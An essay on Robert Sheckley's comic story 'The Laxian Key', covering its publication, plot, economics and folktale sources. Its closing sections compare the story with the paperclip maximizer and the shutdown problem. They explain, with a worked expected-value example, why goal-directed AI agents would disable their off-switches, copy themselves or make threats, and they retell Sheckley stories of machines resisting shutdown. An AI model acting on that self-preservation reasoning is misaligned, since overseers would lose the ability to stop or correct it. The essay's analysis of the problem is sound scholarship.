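# Robert Sheckley's "The Laxian Key": a comic story about a machine that cannot be stopped

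## The author, the AAA Ace series and the plot

"The Laxian Key" is a comic science fiction story by the American writer Robert Sheckley, first published in the magazine *Galaxy Science Fiction* in November 1954. Gregor and Arnold, partners in a struggling firm that decontaminates planets, acquire an alien machine called the Free Producer, which makes grey powder endlessly. Only a Laxian Key can turn it off, and the partners do not have one. Their predicament resembles two much later ideas about artificial intelligence. One is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that pursues a trivial goal with great intelligence and no limit. The other is the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable, goal-directed AI that does useful work without trying to prevent or cause its own shutdown. The story itself is a comedy about easy money, one of a series on that theme.

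### Sheckley and *Galaxy*

Sheckley (1928–2005) was born and educated in New York and published his first story in May 1952. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Sheckley, Robert* divides his career into three periods and says that the first, the short fiction of the 1950s, is almost certainly still the best known. Much of that work appeared in *Galaxy*, and the entry describes his "supple, witty, talkative" writing as especially suited to the magazine. He published some of it under pseudonyms, including nine *Galaxy* stories as Finn O'Donnevan.

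The Online Books Page's list of *Galaxy*'s copyright renewals shows eight Sheckley stories from June to December 1954, including "The Laxian Key". Each issue had one until December, which had two, one of them under the name O'Donnevan.

The Encyclopedia calls these stories elegant and literate, and says that their "mordant humour and sudden plot reversals" set them apart from most magazine science fiction of the time, because the jokes usually make a serious point about how badly modern life can go. It also describes a "corrosive pessimism" that the young Sheckley hid inside the genre's ordinary storytelling conventions. "The Laxian Key" fits the description fairly well, since its plot depends on a reversal that leaves its heroes no better off than before.

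Sheckley often wrote about devices that work as promised but cause their owners trouble, and TV Tropes' *Robert Sheckley* summarises several of these plots. In "The Gun Without a Bang", a man tests a perfect disintegrator on a jungle planet. The weapon kills predators so cleanly that the rest of the pack sees nothing to fear and keeps coming, and its beam also punches holes in his spaceship. He ends up defending himself with a bow and arrow. In "Early Model" (1956), the hero's force field switches itself on at any sign of danger and lets nothing through, so he has to worry about running out of air. In "Something for Nothing", which *Galaxy* printed five months before "The Laxian Key", a man acquires what looks like a wishing machine but is actually a device for placing orders. He is billed more than 18 billion credits and, having already ordered immortality, has to work off the debt in marble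 mines at two or three credits a day.

Sheckley turned mainly to novels in the 1960s, including *The Status Civilization* and *Mindswap*. The Encyclopedia describes their typical hero as an innocent like Voltaire's Candide, who drifts through one alarming place after another. According to the entry, this passive figure did little harm to the short stories but made the novels lose momentum. Sheckley published less in the 1970s and 1980s and spoke openly about writer's block, then started again around 1990 and released at least fifty more stories before his death in December 2005. Several of his plots were made into films. The most direct adaptation was the Italian film *La Decima Vittima* (*The Tenth Victim*, 1965), based on "Seventh Victim".

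### The AAA Ace stories

Sheckley wrote few series, and the AAA Ace stories are the main one in his short fiction. The Encyclopedia reports that they were popular with fans. The name is short for the AAA Ace Interplanetary Decontamination Service, which Gregor and Arnold run with whatever ship they can get. The Encyclopedia attributes the failure of their schemes to bizarre aliens, dubious technology that is usually alien as well, and a general lack of forethought. TV Tropes puts much of the blame on Arnold's repeated get-rich-quick schemes and describes a business that can only "limp along on a shoestring".

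The AAA Ace series has seven stories. The first three ran in consecutive issues of *Galaxy* in 1954: "Milk Run" in September, "Ghost V" in October and "The Laxian Key" in November. "Squirrel Cage" followed in January 1955, "The Lifeboat Mutiny" in April and "The Necessary Thing" in June. The last story, "Sarkanger", came out thirty years later in the January/February 1986 issue of another magazine, *Stardate*.

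"Ghost V" shows what readers of the November issue would have expected. A client hires the firm to investigate strange events on a distant planet. The air there contains a hallucinogen that revives the monsters of the partners' childhood, and the monsters can kill because some part of the mind still believes in them. Gregor and Arnold beat most of them by remembering each one's weakness. The last monster has none, but they survive it by recalling a more general rule, that no monster can see a child under a blanket, and staying in their bunks until the drug wears off. In both "Ghost V" and "The Laxian Key", ordinary means fail against the danger and only one odd thing works, but in "The Laxian Key" nobody can get it.

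### Publication

The November 1954 *Galaxy*, edited by H. L. Gold and priced at 35 cents, opens with another story about a machine that gets out of hand. Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, November 1954* (2021), part of a series reviewing every issue in order, describes Clifford Simak's "How-2", in which a hobbyist receives a robot kit by mistake and assembles it. The robot, Albert, has him order parts and uses them to build more robots, which it regards as its children. The tax authorities then demand capital gains tax, and the kit's manufacturer sues to get all of the robots back. Albert can plan and care about things, but nothing in the published accounts of Sheckley's story suggests that the Free Producer can.

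A French translation came out in March 1955. The earliest book that Author Wars' *The Laxian Key* lists among the story's editions is *The People Trap*, a paperback collection that Dell published in December 1968. Pan published a British edition in 1972, and in 1981 Ace bound the collection together with *Mindswap*. The story also appears in *The Masque of Mañana*, a large hardcover selection that NESFA Press published in 2005. FictionDB's *The People Trap* dates the collection's current ebook to May 2014. The publisher's page, Open Road Media's *The People Trap*, lists fourteen stories, including three from the AAA Ace series, "Ghost V", "The Necessary Thing" and "The Laxian Key".

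The story has had loyal readers, though it is not among the few that the Encyclopedia singles out for praise. One reader, who had remembered it for four decades, bought a used copy of the 1981 Ace volume just to have it again (Fourmilab reading log, 2008). This reader knows of no other story that rests on economics and is also "riotously funny". The log wrongly gives the year of first publication as 1953, and the copyright renewal misspells the title as "The Loxian Key".

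### The plot

This account of the plot is based on two published summaries, not on Sheckley's text. Black Gate covers the opening, and TV Tropes covers the story to the end.

Arnold comes into the office with a Free Producer, a machine he has bought at a very reasonable price. He does not know what it produces, but this does not worry him, because the machine needs no fuel and seems to draw its energy from nowhere. He reasons that whatever comes out must be worth something to somebody, and since it costs nothing to make, the partners can sell it at a profit. His plan leaves out what the product is, who might want it, and whether the owner can choose how much to make.

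The Free Producer makes unlimited quantities of Tangreese, a grey powder that the partners have no use for. Gregor and Arnold then learn that the machine has no ordinary off switch. Only a Laxian Key can stop it, and Arnold's bargain did not include one.

From this point the free energy is part of the trouble. The machine has no fuel to run out of, and because its power comes from nowhere in particular, there is no obvious way to cut it off. Neither summary mentions the partners trying to cut the power or smash the machine. Once the powder has begun to flood their ship, they try to get rid of the machine by selling it.

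The partners hope to sell the machine on the planet Meldge. Tangreese is useless to human beings, but the people of Meldge eat it, so a device that makes it forever at no cost ought to be very valuable to them. A sale would rid the partners of the machine and bring the profit that Arnold had counted on from the start. They would not need a key, since people who eat Tangreese would presumably have no wish to turn the supply off.

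The Meldgen navy nearly blows them to pieces.

It comes out afterwards that the Free Producer is a Meldgen invention and that Meldge already has several. The Meldgens switched theirs on at some point, and they have no Laxian Key either, so tangreese now covers their entire homeworld. The partners had correctly worked out that Meldgens eat the powder, but they assumed this meant Meldgens wanted more of it, and so they brought another running Free Producer to a planet already buried in tangreese.

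The Meldgens do want to do business, however. They tell Gregor and Arnold to come back with a Laxian Key and ask any price they like for it. AAA Ace could hardly hope for a better offer, but the partners have no key. If they had one, they would have used it on their own machine and had no reason to make the trip.

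## How the machine works and why it is funny

Arnold's bargain was never likely to make money. Black Gate's reviewer treats this as obvious from the premise, but finds that the humour "still works 65 years later". A reader who can see the failure coming has to enjoy how it happens, which depends on the machine's design. There is a problem with where its energy comes from, what it makes, how an owner starts and stops it, and where the product can go, and each problem spoils the obvious remedy for another.

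### Energy in, powder out

The machine's energy supply wins Arnold over, and he takes its product to be free. Black Gate describes the energy as drawn from "seemingly nowhere", but *Grey Goo*, the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's survey of stories about runaway matter, describes the Free Producer as making Tangreese "at ruinous cost of energy rather than matter". Energy that really came from nowhere would ruin nobody, but the descriptions can both be right if it comes from somewhere Arnold has not looked. Neither identifies the source or who bears the cost. The joke depends on the word "free" in the machine's name, which Arnold takes to mean "without charge" but which is accurate in the sense of "without restraint".

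A reader's calculation, not taken from any published account, suggests how ruinous the cost could be. Suppose the machine turns energy directly into matter and wastes none. Einstein's formula E = mc² gives the energy needed to make a mass m, where c is the speed of light, about 3 × 10^8 metres per second. One kilogram of powder takes 1 × (3 × 10^8)², or 9 × 10^16 joules. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so this is 25 billion kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents each, they would cost $2.5 billion, or $2.5 million per gram of powder. A machine making one kilogram an hour would use $60 billion worth of electricity a day.

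The published accounts do not establish that the Free Producer works like this. The Encyclopedia entry contrasts energy with matter, which suggests conversion, but it never mentions conversion, and its wording would also fit some other very wasteful process. The calculation does show that a product can need no raw material and still be extremely expensive, but Arnold assumes that a machine that uses nothing up costs nothing to run.

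The output is a plainer joke. A machine with such a grand name ought to make something wonderful, but it makes grey powder. Arnold was right that somebody could use the powder; his mistake was about quantity. An ordinary manufacturer adjusts production to demand, but the Free Producer's output has no connection with what anyone wants. The partners therefore need a customer who can use the powder and will want that much of it for ever.

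### The missing part

Starting a Free Producer seems to take no special equipment or judgement. TV Tropes remarks that Meldge apparently had "enough morons to turn them on". Stopping one takes a separate part, which the Encyclopedia's entry describes, in the language of toy packaging, as "not included". Sheckley reverses the familiar joke about toys sold without batteries. A toy without batteries will not start, so the buyer notices the problem at once and loses little, but the buyer of a Free Producer discovers the omission only when he wants to stop a machine that is already running.

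The missing key makes the machine's other faults worse. If the partners could switch the machine off, its useless product would be a small disappointment, and its endless supply of energy would be harmless. Without the key, Gregor and Arnold are aboard a ship of fixed size with a pile of powder that grows whatever they do.

The last joke works only because selling the machine on Meldge is a good plan. If Sheckley had told readers about the glut on Meldge at the start, the voyage would merely look stupid. Instead, the partners overlook one fact that they could fairly easily have guessed, which is that the people with the best reason to build a machine for making Tangreese are the people who eat it. Their customers turn out to have the same problem as the partners, but across a whole planet.

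### A price below zero

John Walker, the reader who bought a second-hand copy for this one story, avoids giving away the plot in Fourmilab (2008) and asks his readers only to "imagine the ultimate implications of 'it's free!'" He also warns them not to expect character development in Sheckley's stories, where the people are "props for the idea". That is a fair description of "The Laxian Key", in which the idea is an economic one and Gregor and Arnold need hardly any psychology beyond a weakness for bargains.

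A buyer will pay at most what a sack of Tangreese is worth to him, minus the cost of getting rid of what he cannot use. Human beings have no use for the powder but would have to pay to dispose of it, so the price is negative, and they will take a sack only if somebody pays them, much as a household pays to have its rubbish collected. A hungry Meldgen would pay a positive price. But Tangreese already covers Meldge, so another sack is a nuisance there because it feeds nobody who would otherwise go without and still has to go somewhere. The partners reasoned from the value of food to people who live on it, but the price depends on the value of one more sack.

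Owning the machine is worse than owning any number of sacks of powder, because its owner also owns all the powder it will ever make. Without a key to stop it, the disposal bills never end, so any "very reasonable price" Arnold paid was too high, and the seller should have paid him. The published summaries do not explain why the seller let the machine go so cheaply, but anyone who understood it would have been glad to get rid of it.

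With a key, an owner could run the machine when food was short and stop it when there was enough, which would make the machine very valuable. The key could not clear away the powder already on Meldge, but it would keep the pile from growing, so it is reasonable for the Meldgens to offer any price for it. Their planet has unlimited food but lacks this small piece of hardware, which a Free Producer cannot make.

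Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) later helped to popularise a slogan for this kind of lesson, "tanstaafl", short for "there ain't no such thing as a free lunch", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Economics*. Sheckley's joke, twelve years earlier, is slightly different. The Free Producer does make a free lunch, at least for Meldgens, but it can't be stopped.

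### The salt mill and the broom

The Encyclopedia's *Grey Goo* entry calls the story an update of the folktale about a mill that endlessly ground out salt. The folklorist Ashliman collects several versions in *Why the Sea Is Salty* (2008). In the Norwegian one, a poor man trades a side of bacon to the devil for a hand-mill that will grind anything, and an old man outside the gates of hell teaches him how to handle it. His rich brother buys the mill for three hundred dollars without learning how to stop it. He tells it to grind herrings and broth, nearly drowns in his own kitchen, and runs to his brother with the flood close behind him. The poor brother won't take the mill back until he gets another three hundred dollars.

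The second payment is a negative price in the strict sense. The rich brother values the mill at three hundred dollars before he uses it and at minus three hundred afterwards, and the only change is that the mill is running and he cannot stop it.

Later a ship's captain buys the mill, hoping that it will spare him long voyages to fetch salt. This hope makes him much like Arnold. He hurries off before the owner can change his mind, without asking how the mill works. At sea he orders salt. The mill fills the ship, sinks it, and goes on grinding at the bottom, which is the tale's explanation for why the sea is salty.

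Goethe's ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice") has a similar plot. A pupil sets a broom to carrying water while his master is out. He cannot make it stop, so he splits it in two, and both halves fetch water. The house floods until the sorcerer comes home and orders the brooms back into the corner. Ashliman's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2008) reprints a much older version by the ancient satirist Lucian, in which a young man in Egypt overhears the three syllables that turn a pestle into a servant. Years later he tells his friends that he can still bring the pestle to life but cannot change it back.

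| Device | What starts it | What stops it | Why it keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian hand-mill | An order to grind | A method that the first owner knows | The captain leaves without asking |
| Danish coffee mill | "Grind", and the name of the thing | "Stop, little mill" | The thief never learned the exact words |
| German mill | A spoken formula | A second formula | The captain forces a boy to tell him only the first |
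| Goethe's broom | A spell | The sorcerer's command | The sorcerer is out |
| Free Producer | Switching it on | A Laxian Key | Neither the partners nor the inventors have a key |

In the first four cases, somebody knows the words or the knack that stops the device and could pass it on in a moment. The disaster happens because the user was too hasty or too greedy to learn it. Gregor and Arnold instead need an object, the Laxian Key, so being told how to stop the machine is not enough. Asking more questions would have saved them only if they had asked before switching it on.

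Sheckley also removes the rescuer. Goethe's apprentice calls for his master, who comes, and the rich brother can run to the poor one. Gregor and Arnold unknowingly fly to the people who invented their machine, but the inventors are overwhelmed by powder themselves. This is the best joke in the story, and it works better for a reader who half remembers the old tale and expects the machine's makers to know the word that stops it.

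The folktales differ from Sheckley's story in other ways. Their mills grind whatever the owner asks for, whereas the Free Producer makes only one thing. Ashliman points out a closer parallel, the Grimm brothers' "Sweet Porridge", in which a magic pot makes only porridge. Some versions of the salt tale have no missing command. In the Icelandic one, two enslaved women turn the millstones for a sea king named Mysingr, who could have stopped the mill by telling them to stop. At midnight they ask whether he is tired of salt, he tells them to go on, and the ship sinks. The Danish and German versions are also moral tales, since the men who drown have thrown a boy overboard to get the mill. Arnold paid for his machine honestly and is guilty only of carelessness.

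One of the Scottish tales in Ashliman's collection has a counterpart to the machine's energy supply. A farmer's wife turns a pin in the wall, and milk flows out, seemingly from nowhere. A tailor's apprentice spies on her, turns the pin himself and cannot turn it back, so he and his friends fill every tub in the house. When she returns, she tells them that they have drained all the neighbours' cows in the valley.

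### Why the machine is not grey goo

"Grey goo" is the popular name for a nanotechnology disaster, usually one in which machines too small to see copy themselves without limit and turn everything they can reach into more of themselves. The Encyclopedia's entry starts with novels in which this happens, then discusses precursors such as the film *The Blob* (1958), stories about people who dissolve into slime, and then, "still more tangentially", "The Laxian Key".

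The Free Producer only loosely resembles grey goo, because it makes powder and never makes another Free Producer. If one tiny machine copied itself every hour, and every copy did the same, there would be about a thousand machines after ten hours and about a trillion after forty. A Free Producer running at a steady rate for forty hours makes only forty times as much powder as it made in the first hour. That is a serious nuisance on a spaceship, but burying a planet took several machines and presumably a long time. Tangreese is also inert, so it does its damage by piling up, whereas grey goo consumes whatever it touches.

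Two of the neighbouring stories come closer to goo than Sheckley's does. In the German salt tale, the captain chops up the mill with his sword, and every piece becomes a little mill that grinds salt. In Simak's "How-2", from the same issue of *Galaxy*, the robot builds more robots. The entry's other comic example, Jasper Fforde's *Lost in a Good Book* (2002), involves food, as "The Laxian Key" does. In Fforde's novel, a pink goo threatens to turn all life on Earth into a dessert called Dream Topping. The characters get rid of it by sending it into the distant past, where it helps to start evolution, but nobody on Meldge has found anywhere to put what their machine makes.

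### Abundance as a burden in *Galaxy*

A story about too much of a good thing suited *Galaxy*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Galaxy Science Fiction* entry says the magazine under Gold was most identified with the irony and social satire of writers such as Frederik Pohl, Damon Knight and Sheckley. Much of the satire concerned money and shopping. The Encyclopedia's *Economics* entry cites *The Space Merchants*, by Pohl and C. M. Kornbluth, which *Galaxy* serialised in 1952 as "Gravy Planet". In that novel the American economy depends on extravagant consumption, and advertising has become central to government. Sheckley's "Cost of Living", from December 1952, is about middle-class parents who can keep up their standard of living only by mortgaging their children's future earnings.

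Of these satires, Pohl's "The Midas Plague" is the closest to "The Laxian Key". It came out in April 1954, seven months earlier. Stoddard's *Economics in Science Fiction* describes its opening, in which a poor man who owns a mansion marries a rich woman from a modest cottage. Cheap energy and robot labour have produced so many goods that consuming them has become a duty, with quotas and punishments, and the duty falls hardest on the poor. The bride, who grew up with the privilege of living simply, is made miserable by her new possessions.

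Pohl's society imposes its quotas for fear of a depression. If goods go unsold, firms lose money and dismiss workers, who then buy less, so more goods go unsold. Stoddard traces this fear to the 1930s, when John Maynard Keynes revived a worry that economists since Jean-Baptiste Say had considered a fallacy. Stoddard sides with Say, arguing that the profits owners do not spend on themselves go into buildings, equipment and wages, and so return as demand for goods.

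The situation on Meldge does not depend on who wins that argument, which is about a glut of everything at once. Meldge has a glut of one product, which both sides would accept is common. Such a glut normally ends when the price falls and some producers give up. On Meldge the price can fall below zero and the Free Producers will still make as much as before. A falling price works by giving people a reason to stop, but the Meldgens have long wanted to stop and cannot turn the machines off.

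Cheap production has become a burden in both stories. Pohl's citizens could close their factories, but they fear the slump that would follow, so they wear themselves out consuming. The Meldgens have no such fear and would switch off their machines if they could buy a key.

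## Comparison with the paperclip maximizer and the shutdown problem

TV Tropes lists "The Laxian Key" under "No Off Button". The same page lists two other Sheckley stories, "Watchbird" and "The Minimum Man", under "A.I. Is a Crapshoot", its heading for artificial intelligence that goes wrong. Its contributors evidently think of the Free Producer as a machine that lacks a switch, not as one that has a mind. No critic writing in English or Russian seems to have compared it with a paperclip maximizer, so any such comparison is an analysis made with hindsight, not an accepted reading of the story or evidence of what Sheckley meant.

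### Endless paperclips and endless powder

GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in a community reference work on AI, traces the first mention of the paperclip maximizer to a mailing list post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the example widely known, beginning with a paper in 2003. Paperclips suit the example because nobody has strong feelings about them and nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer.

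An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would try to become more intelligent, because that would let it make more of them. It would use its new abilities to improve itself again, and eventually turn the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It would not be hostile to people, but it would use up the resources they need to live. It would not choose a better goal, because it would judge every choice by the number of paperclips that result, and changing its goal would mean fewer. According to GreaterWrong, the scenario does not require rapid self-improvement. In a society that already leaves most things to machines, a moderately capable AI might take over the rest with some fairly narrow trick.

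The Free Producer also makes one product without limit, uses a great deal of energy and harms the people who invented it. These similarities are real, but they aren't specific to AI. A burst water main releases water until someone closes the valve, which may require a special key. Much of the water is wasted, and it can flood the town that laid the pipe.

A paperclip maximizer has a model of the world and makes plans. If one were aboard Gregor and Arnold's ship, making powder instead of paperclips, it would recognize that a full hold would slow production, and it might open a hatch or steer for somewhere with more room. It would also recognize that two men with a key to turn it off were a threat to its output. Nothing in the published summaries suggests that the Free Producer notices anything, speeds up, or acts to stay on. It would presumably keep filling the ship until there was no room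 for more powder.

The story also fits poorly with the lesson Yudkowsky says he intended. Many people take the paperclip maximizer to be an AI whose makers asked for paperclips and got far too many. Specialists call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the makers specified the wrong goal. According to GreaterWrong, Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind a failure of inner alignment, in which the makers give the AI one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans. The Free Producer has no internal goal that could drift. The Meldgens eat Tangreese, so they presumably wanted a machine that made it, and they got one. If the story matches either version, it is the popular one, in which the request is reasonable but leaves out a limit.

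### Having no switch and guarding the switch

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) divides the problem into three requirements. The AI must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button. It must not try to prevent or cause the button being pressed. Otherwise, it must pursue its goals competently. The last requirement matters because if the only docile agents developers can build are useless, they may decide to build useful ones that nobody can stop.

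Thornley shows where the difficulty begins by comparing MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, with an imagined agent called Robot. MuZero does not know that people can turn it off and could not prevent them if it did, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. Robot knows about its off-switch, can interfere with it and has a goal to achieve, so whether it shuts down depends partly on what Robot wants. Robot need not be conscious for the argument to hold, as long as it acts as if it knew these things and wanted to reach its goal.

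By this test the Free Producer belongs with MuZero. It has no wishes that could get in the way, and anyone with a Laxian Key could presumably stop it at once. Gregor and Arnold can't stop it because they don't have a key. Robot's owners, however, may have a way to stop Robot but find that it has a reason to keep them from using it.

An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown without fearing death. Thornley quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that wants to fetch coffee, or to do nearly anything else, will usually do it better if it is still running. It might therefore disable the switch, make threats, copy itself to other computers or cut off people's access to its power supply. The Free Producer is also hard to unplug, but because of its design rather than anything it has done to protect itself.

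An invented example puts numbers on the reason to resist. Suppose an agent makes 100 kg of powder an hour, has 1,000 hours of work ahead of it and cares only about how much powder it makes. If nobody interferes, it will make 100,000 kg. It believes there is a 50% chance that someone is about to press the button, in which case it will make nothing more. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect

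0.5 × 100,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 50,000 kg.

If the agent can disable the button for certain by giving up *c* kilograms of powder, it can expect 100,000 − *c* kilograms, which is the better result whenever *c* is less than 50,000. It would therefore give up 49,000 kg, nearly half of all the powder it could make, to disable the button.

The same calculation works for other odds. If the chance of shutdown is *g* when the agent leaves the button alone and *f* when it interferes, and its remaining output is *V*, the agent gains by interfering whenever doing so uses up less than (*g* − *f*) × *V*. If its best effort only reduces the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%, it will still give up as much as 40,000 kg. It will give up as much as 1,000 kg to avoid even a 1% chance of shutdown. A Free Producer facing the same odds would lose the same amount of powder on average, but would do nothing to prevent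 it because it does not calculate its expected loss.

The agent in this example is very simple and maximises an expected total. Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. Roughly, the first is that agents that prefer the button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, while agents that prefer it pressed will try to get it pressed. The second suggests that an agent able to tell outcomes apart well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third is that agents patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept a larger loss.

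The more the invented agent values future powder, the more it will give up to avoid shutdown. If it values each hour's powder at 90% of the previous hour's, its 1,000 hours of work are worth only about 1,000 kg to it at the start, and it will give up no more than 500 kg to remove a 50% risk of shutdown. At 99%, the limit rises to about 5,000 kg, and with no discount it is 50,000 kg. An owner could make the agent less inclined to guard its switch by making it short-sighted, but it would then also neglect a repair that took until next week to make up for the powder it used.

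The theorems depend on certain conditions, and an agent that violated one of these conditions might leave its shutdown button alone. One condition is that the agent's preference between two options does not change when a third becomes available. Thornley proposes looking for a condition that developers could train a useful agent to violate, and whose violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. On a first look, he finds none that clearly meets both requirements.

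Evidence from real systems suggested the same thing before the paper came out. Thornley cites work from 2022 in which language models sometimes expressed a wish to avoid shutdown because it would keep them from achieving their goals. This shows what the models wrote, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes another experiment, in which game-playing programs trained to seek novelty learned to avoid dying. Death returned them to the start of the game, which was no longer new to them.

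### An AI that wants to be off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers making shutdown the AI's main goal, an idea earlier researchers had also discussed. An AI that switched itself off immediately would be useless, so its owners would make shutdown difficult and give it a second goal, such as answering questions, to pursue if it could not achieve the first. Alternatively, they would promise to turn it off once it had done a reasonable job. An AI too weak to shut itself down would do the work, while one that became dangerously capable would switch itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high.

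Conitzer suggests placing the AI inside two enclosures, one within the other. The outer one should be as hard to escape as possible. The inner one should be weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI break out, with a simple off-switch just outside. If the owners are worried about unrestricted web access, for example, they can set up a public website that turns the AI off as soon as it visits. If they are worried about manipulation, they can set puzzles about other people's thinking that are easier than manipulating anyone, and let the AI out of the inner enclosure when it solves them.

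A Free Producer with this goal would have helped search for a Laxian Key. It might also have tried something worse, and Conitzer admits that the plan is far from foolproof. An AI could turn itself off by blowing up the world. It might first create other AIs to make sure it stayed off, or reshape its surroundings to improve its chances of success. If its goal is to press the button, it may find a way to do so that leaves it running, and if its goal is to be off, it may choose a method nobody wanted. Training may also give it a goal its makers did not intend.

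The AI's owners are another weak point. When it turns itself off, they may be tempted to switch it back on with a stronger barrier against self-shutdown, and to repeat this until it shuts down too late. Or the AI may work well for years while people come to depend on it, and then discover how to shut itself down. Their trouble would be the opposite of that on Meldge, where the machine cannot be stopped.

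The proposal is meant to change what the AI wants, but a developer also needs a switch that works. If a central system could stop any machine within a minute of a halt order, a machine making 100 kg of powder an hour would produce less than 2 kg before it stopped. Such a system would provide the means of stopping a machine, which Gregor and Arnold lack, but it would not by itself remove any reason an AI might have to interfere with the order or with the people who give it.

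### Two Sheckley machines that do resist

Sheckley had already written about machines with such a reason in *Watchbird* (Sheckley, 1953), which *Galaxy* published 21 months before "The Laxian Key". Its flying robots detect murderers by their brain waves and glands and stun them before they can strike. Some murderers show no such signs, so without learning circuits the watchbirds would stop only about 70% of murders. The manufacturers therefore let them learn new ways to recognise murder, which their instructions define as violence that stops the functions of a living organism. Each bird passes what it learns to all the others.

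At first the watchbirds halve violent crime, then halve it again. Then one knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Others prevent an execution, stop a farmer whipping his horse, and drive a surgeon away from a patient, who dies. They then protect fish, crops and the soil itself, so nobody can plough. Because their definition of murder keeps widening, they count more murders than before they started. They conclude that stunning people has failed and begin to kill them.

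In Sheckley's "Watchbird", the government orders a temporary shutdown, but the watchbirds have no central control, and engineers can turn them off only one at a time, when each bird comes in for its weekly check. One manufacturer turns off about a quarter of his. The remaining birds add this to what they know about living things and conclude that they are alive, so anyone who switches one off is committing murder. They knock out an engineer who tries it and stop coming in. Sheckley says explicitly that the birds have no consciousness, and the manufacturer Gelsen is astonished, because nobody had given them a sense of self-preservation.

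This is close to the shutdown problem, but the reasoning differs. Russell's coffee-fetching robot protects itself in order to get the coffee. Sheckley's watchbird reasons that it is a living organism and that its task is to protect living organisms, though it could have reasoned that it will prevent no murders once it is off. It protects itself because its makers left a definition open. The chief engineer sees the mistake too late and says they should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen answers that to do so they would have had to know exactly what murder is, and then they would not have needed watchbirds.

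Gelsen proposes letting the watchbirds wear out, which would take six months to a year. With crops failing, the government instead orders armoured machines called Hawks to hunt the watchbirds down. The Hawks also learn, and their makers leave out any restricting circuits to save time. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers other kinds of living organisms to kill. The University of Sydney blog post *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* calls the story a cautionary tale about AI solutions to human problems and blames the disaster on learning combined with absolute literal-mindedness. So "Watchbird", unlike "The Laxian Key", has a published reading as a story about AI.

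Gregor and Arnold have the same kind of trouble in "The Lifeboat Mutiny" (1955). As Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1955* explains, they buy a used lifeboat that its makers, the Dromes, designed to keep Dromes alive at all costs. The Dromes were a lizard-like people who lived at twenty below zero and found water poisonous. The boat is still fighting a war that ended five hundred years ago, and it mistakes the partners for Drome soldiers who have gone mad. It chills the cabin, offers them food that tastes like clay and machine oil, and decides to take them to the south pole for their health.

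This boat does have an off-switch, but when Arnold reaches for it, he gets an electric shock, and the boat tells him that only a decommissioning officer may turn it off. Tangent Online's *X Minus One*, reviewing a radio version, says the boat's devotion to its prime directive "would make HAL 9000 envious". HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills its crew, while the boat means only to save its passengers, which makes the boat harder to argue with. Gregor and Arnold claim to be a suicide squad under orders to land. The boat believes them but refuses to land, because protecting its occupants outranks every other order.

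The partners escape by drinking water, which the boat considers fatal, and lying still. It reads a burial service and drops them into the sea near the island where their ship is waiting. They never turn the boat off, but once it believes they are dead, it has no one left to protect and no reason to hold them.

"The Lifeboat Mutiny" therefore illustrates the shutdown problem most neatly, because the switch is within reach and a machine with a goal will not let anyone use it. The machine's goal is decent, however, and the trouble comes from beliefs that are five centuries out of date. "Watchbird" best fits the AI argument as a whole, because its machines also stretch a goal far beyond what their makers wanted, on a scale that threatens everyone's food. "The Laxian Key" comes third because its machine produces runaway output but does not resist being stopped.

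The Free Producer is a mindless machine, so it cannot help explain why an AI agent might guard its off switch or how to train one that would not. But because the machine has no motives, the story isolates the mistake of starting something before making sure that there is a way to stop it. "Watchbird" contains the same mistake alongside a more dramatic one. The manufacturers had thousands of armed machines in the air and could turn each of them off only at its weekly check, so even a perfectly obedient watchbird could have gone on attacking fishermen for days after the order to shut down.
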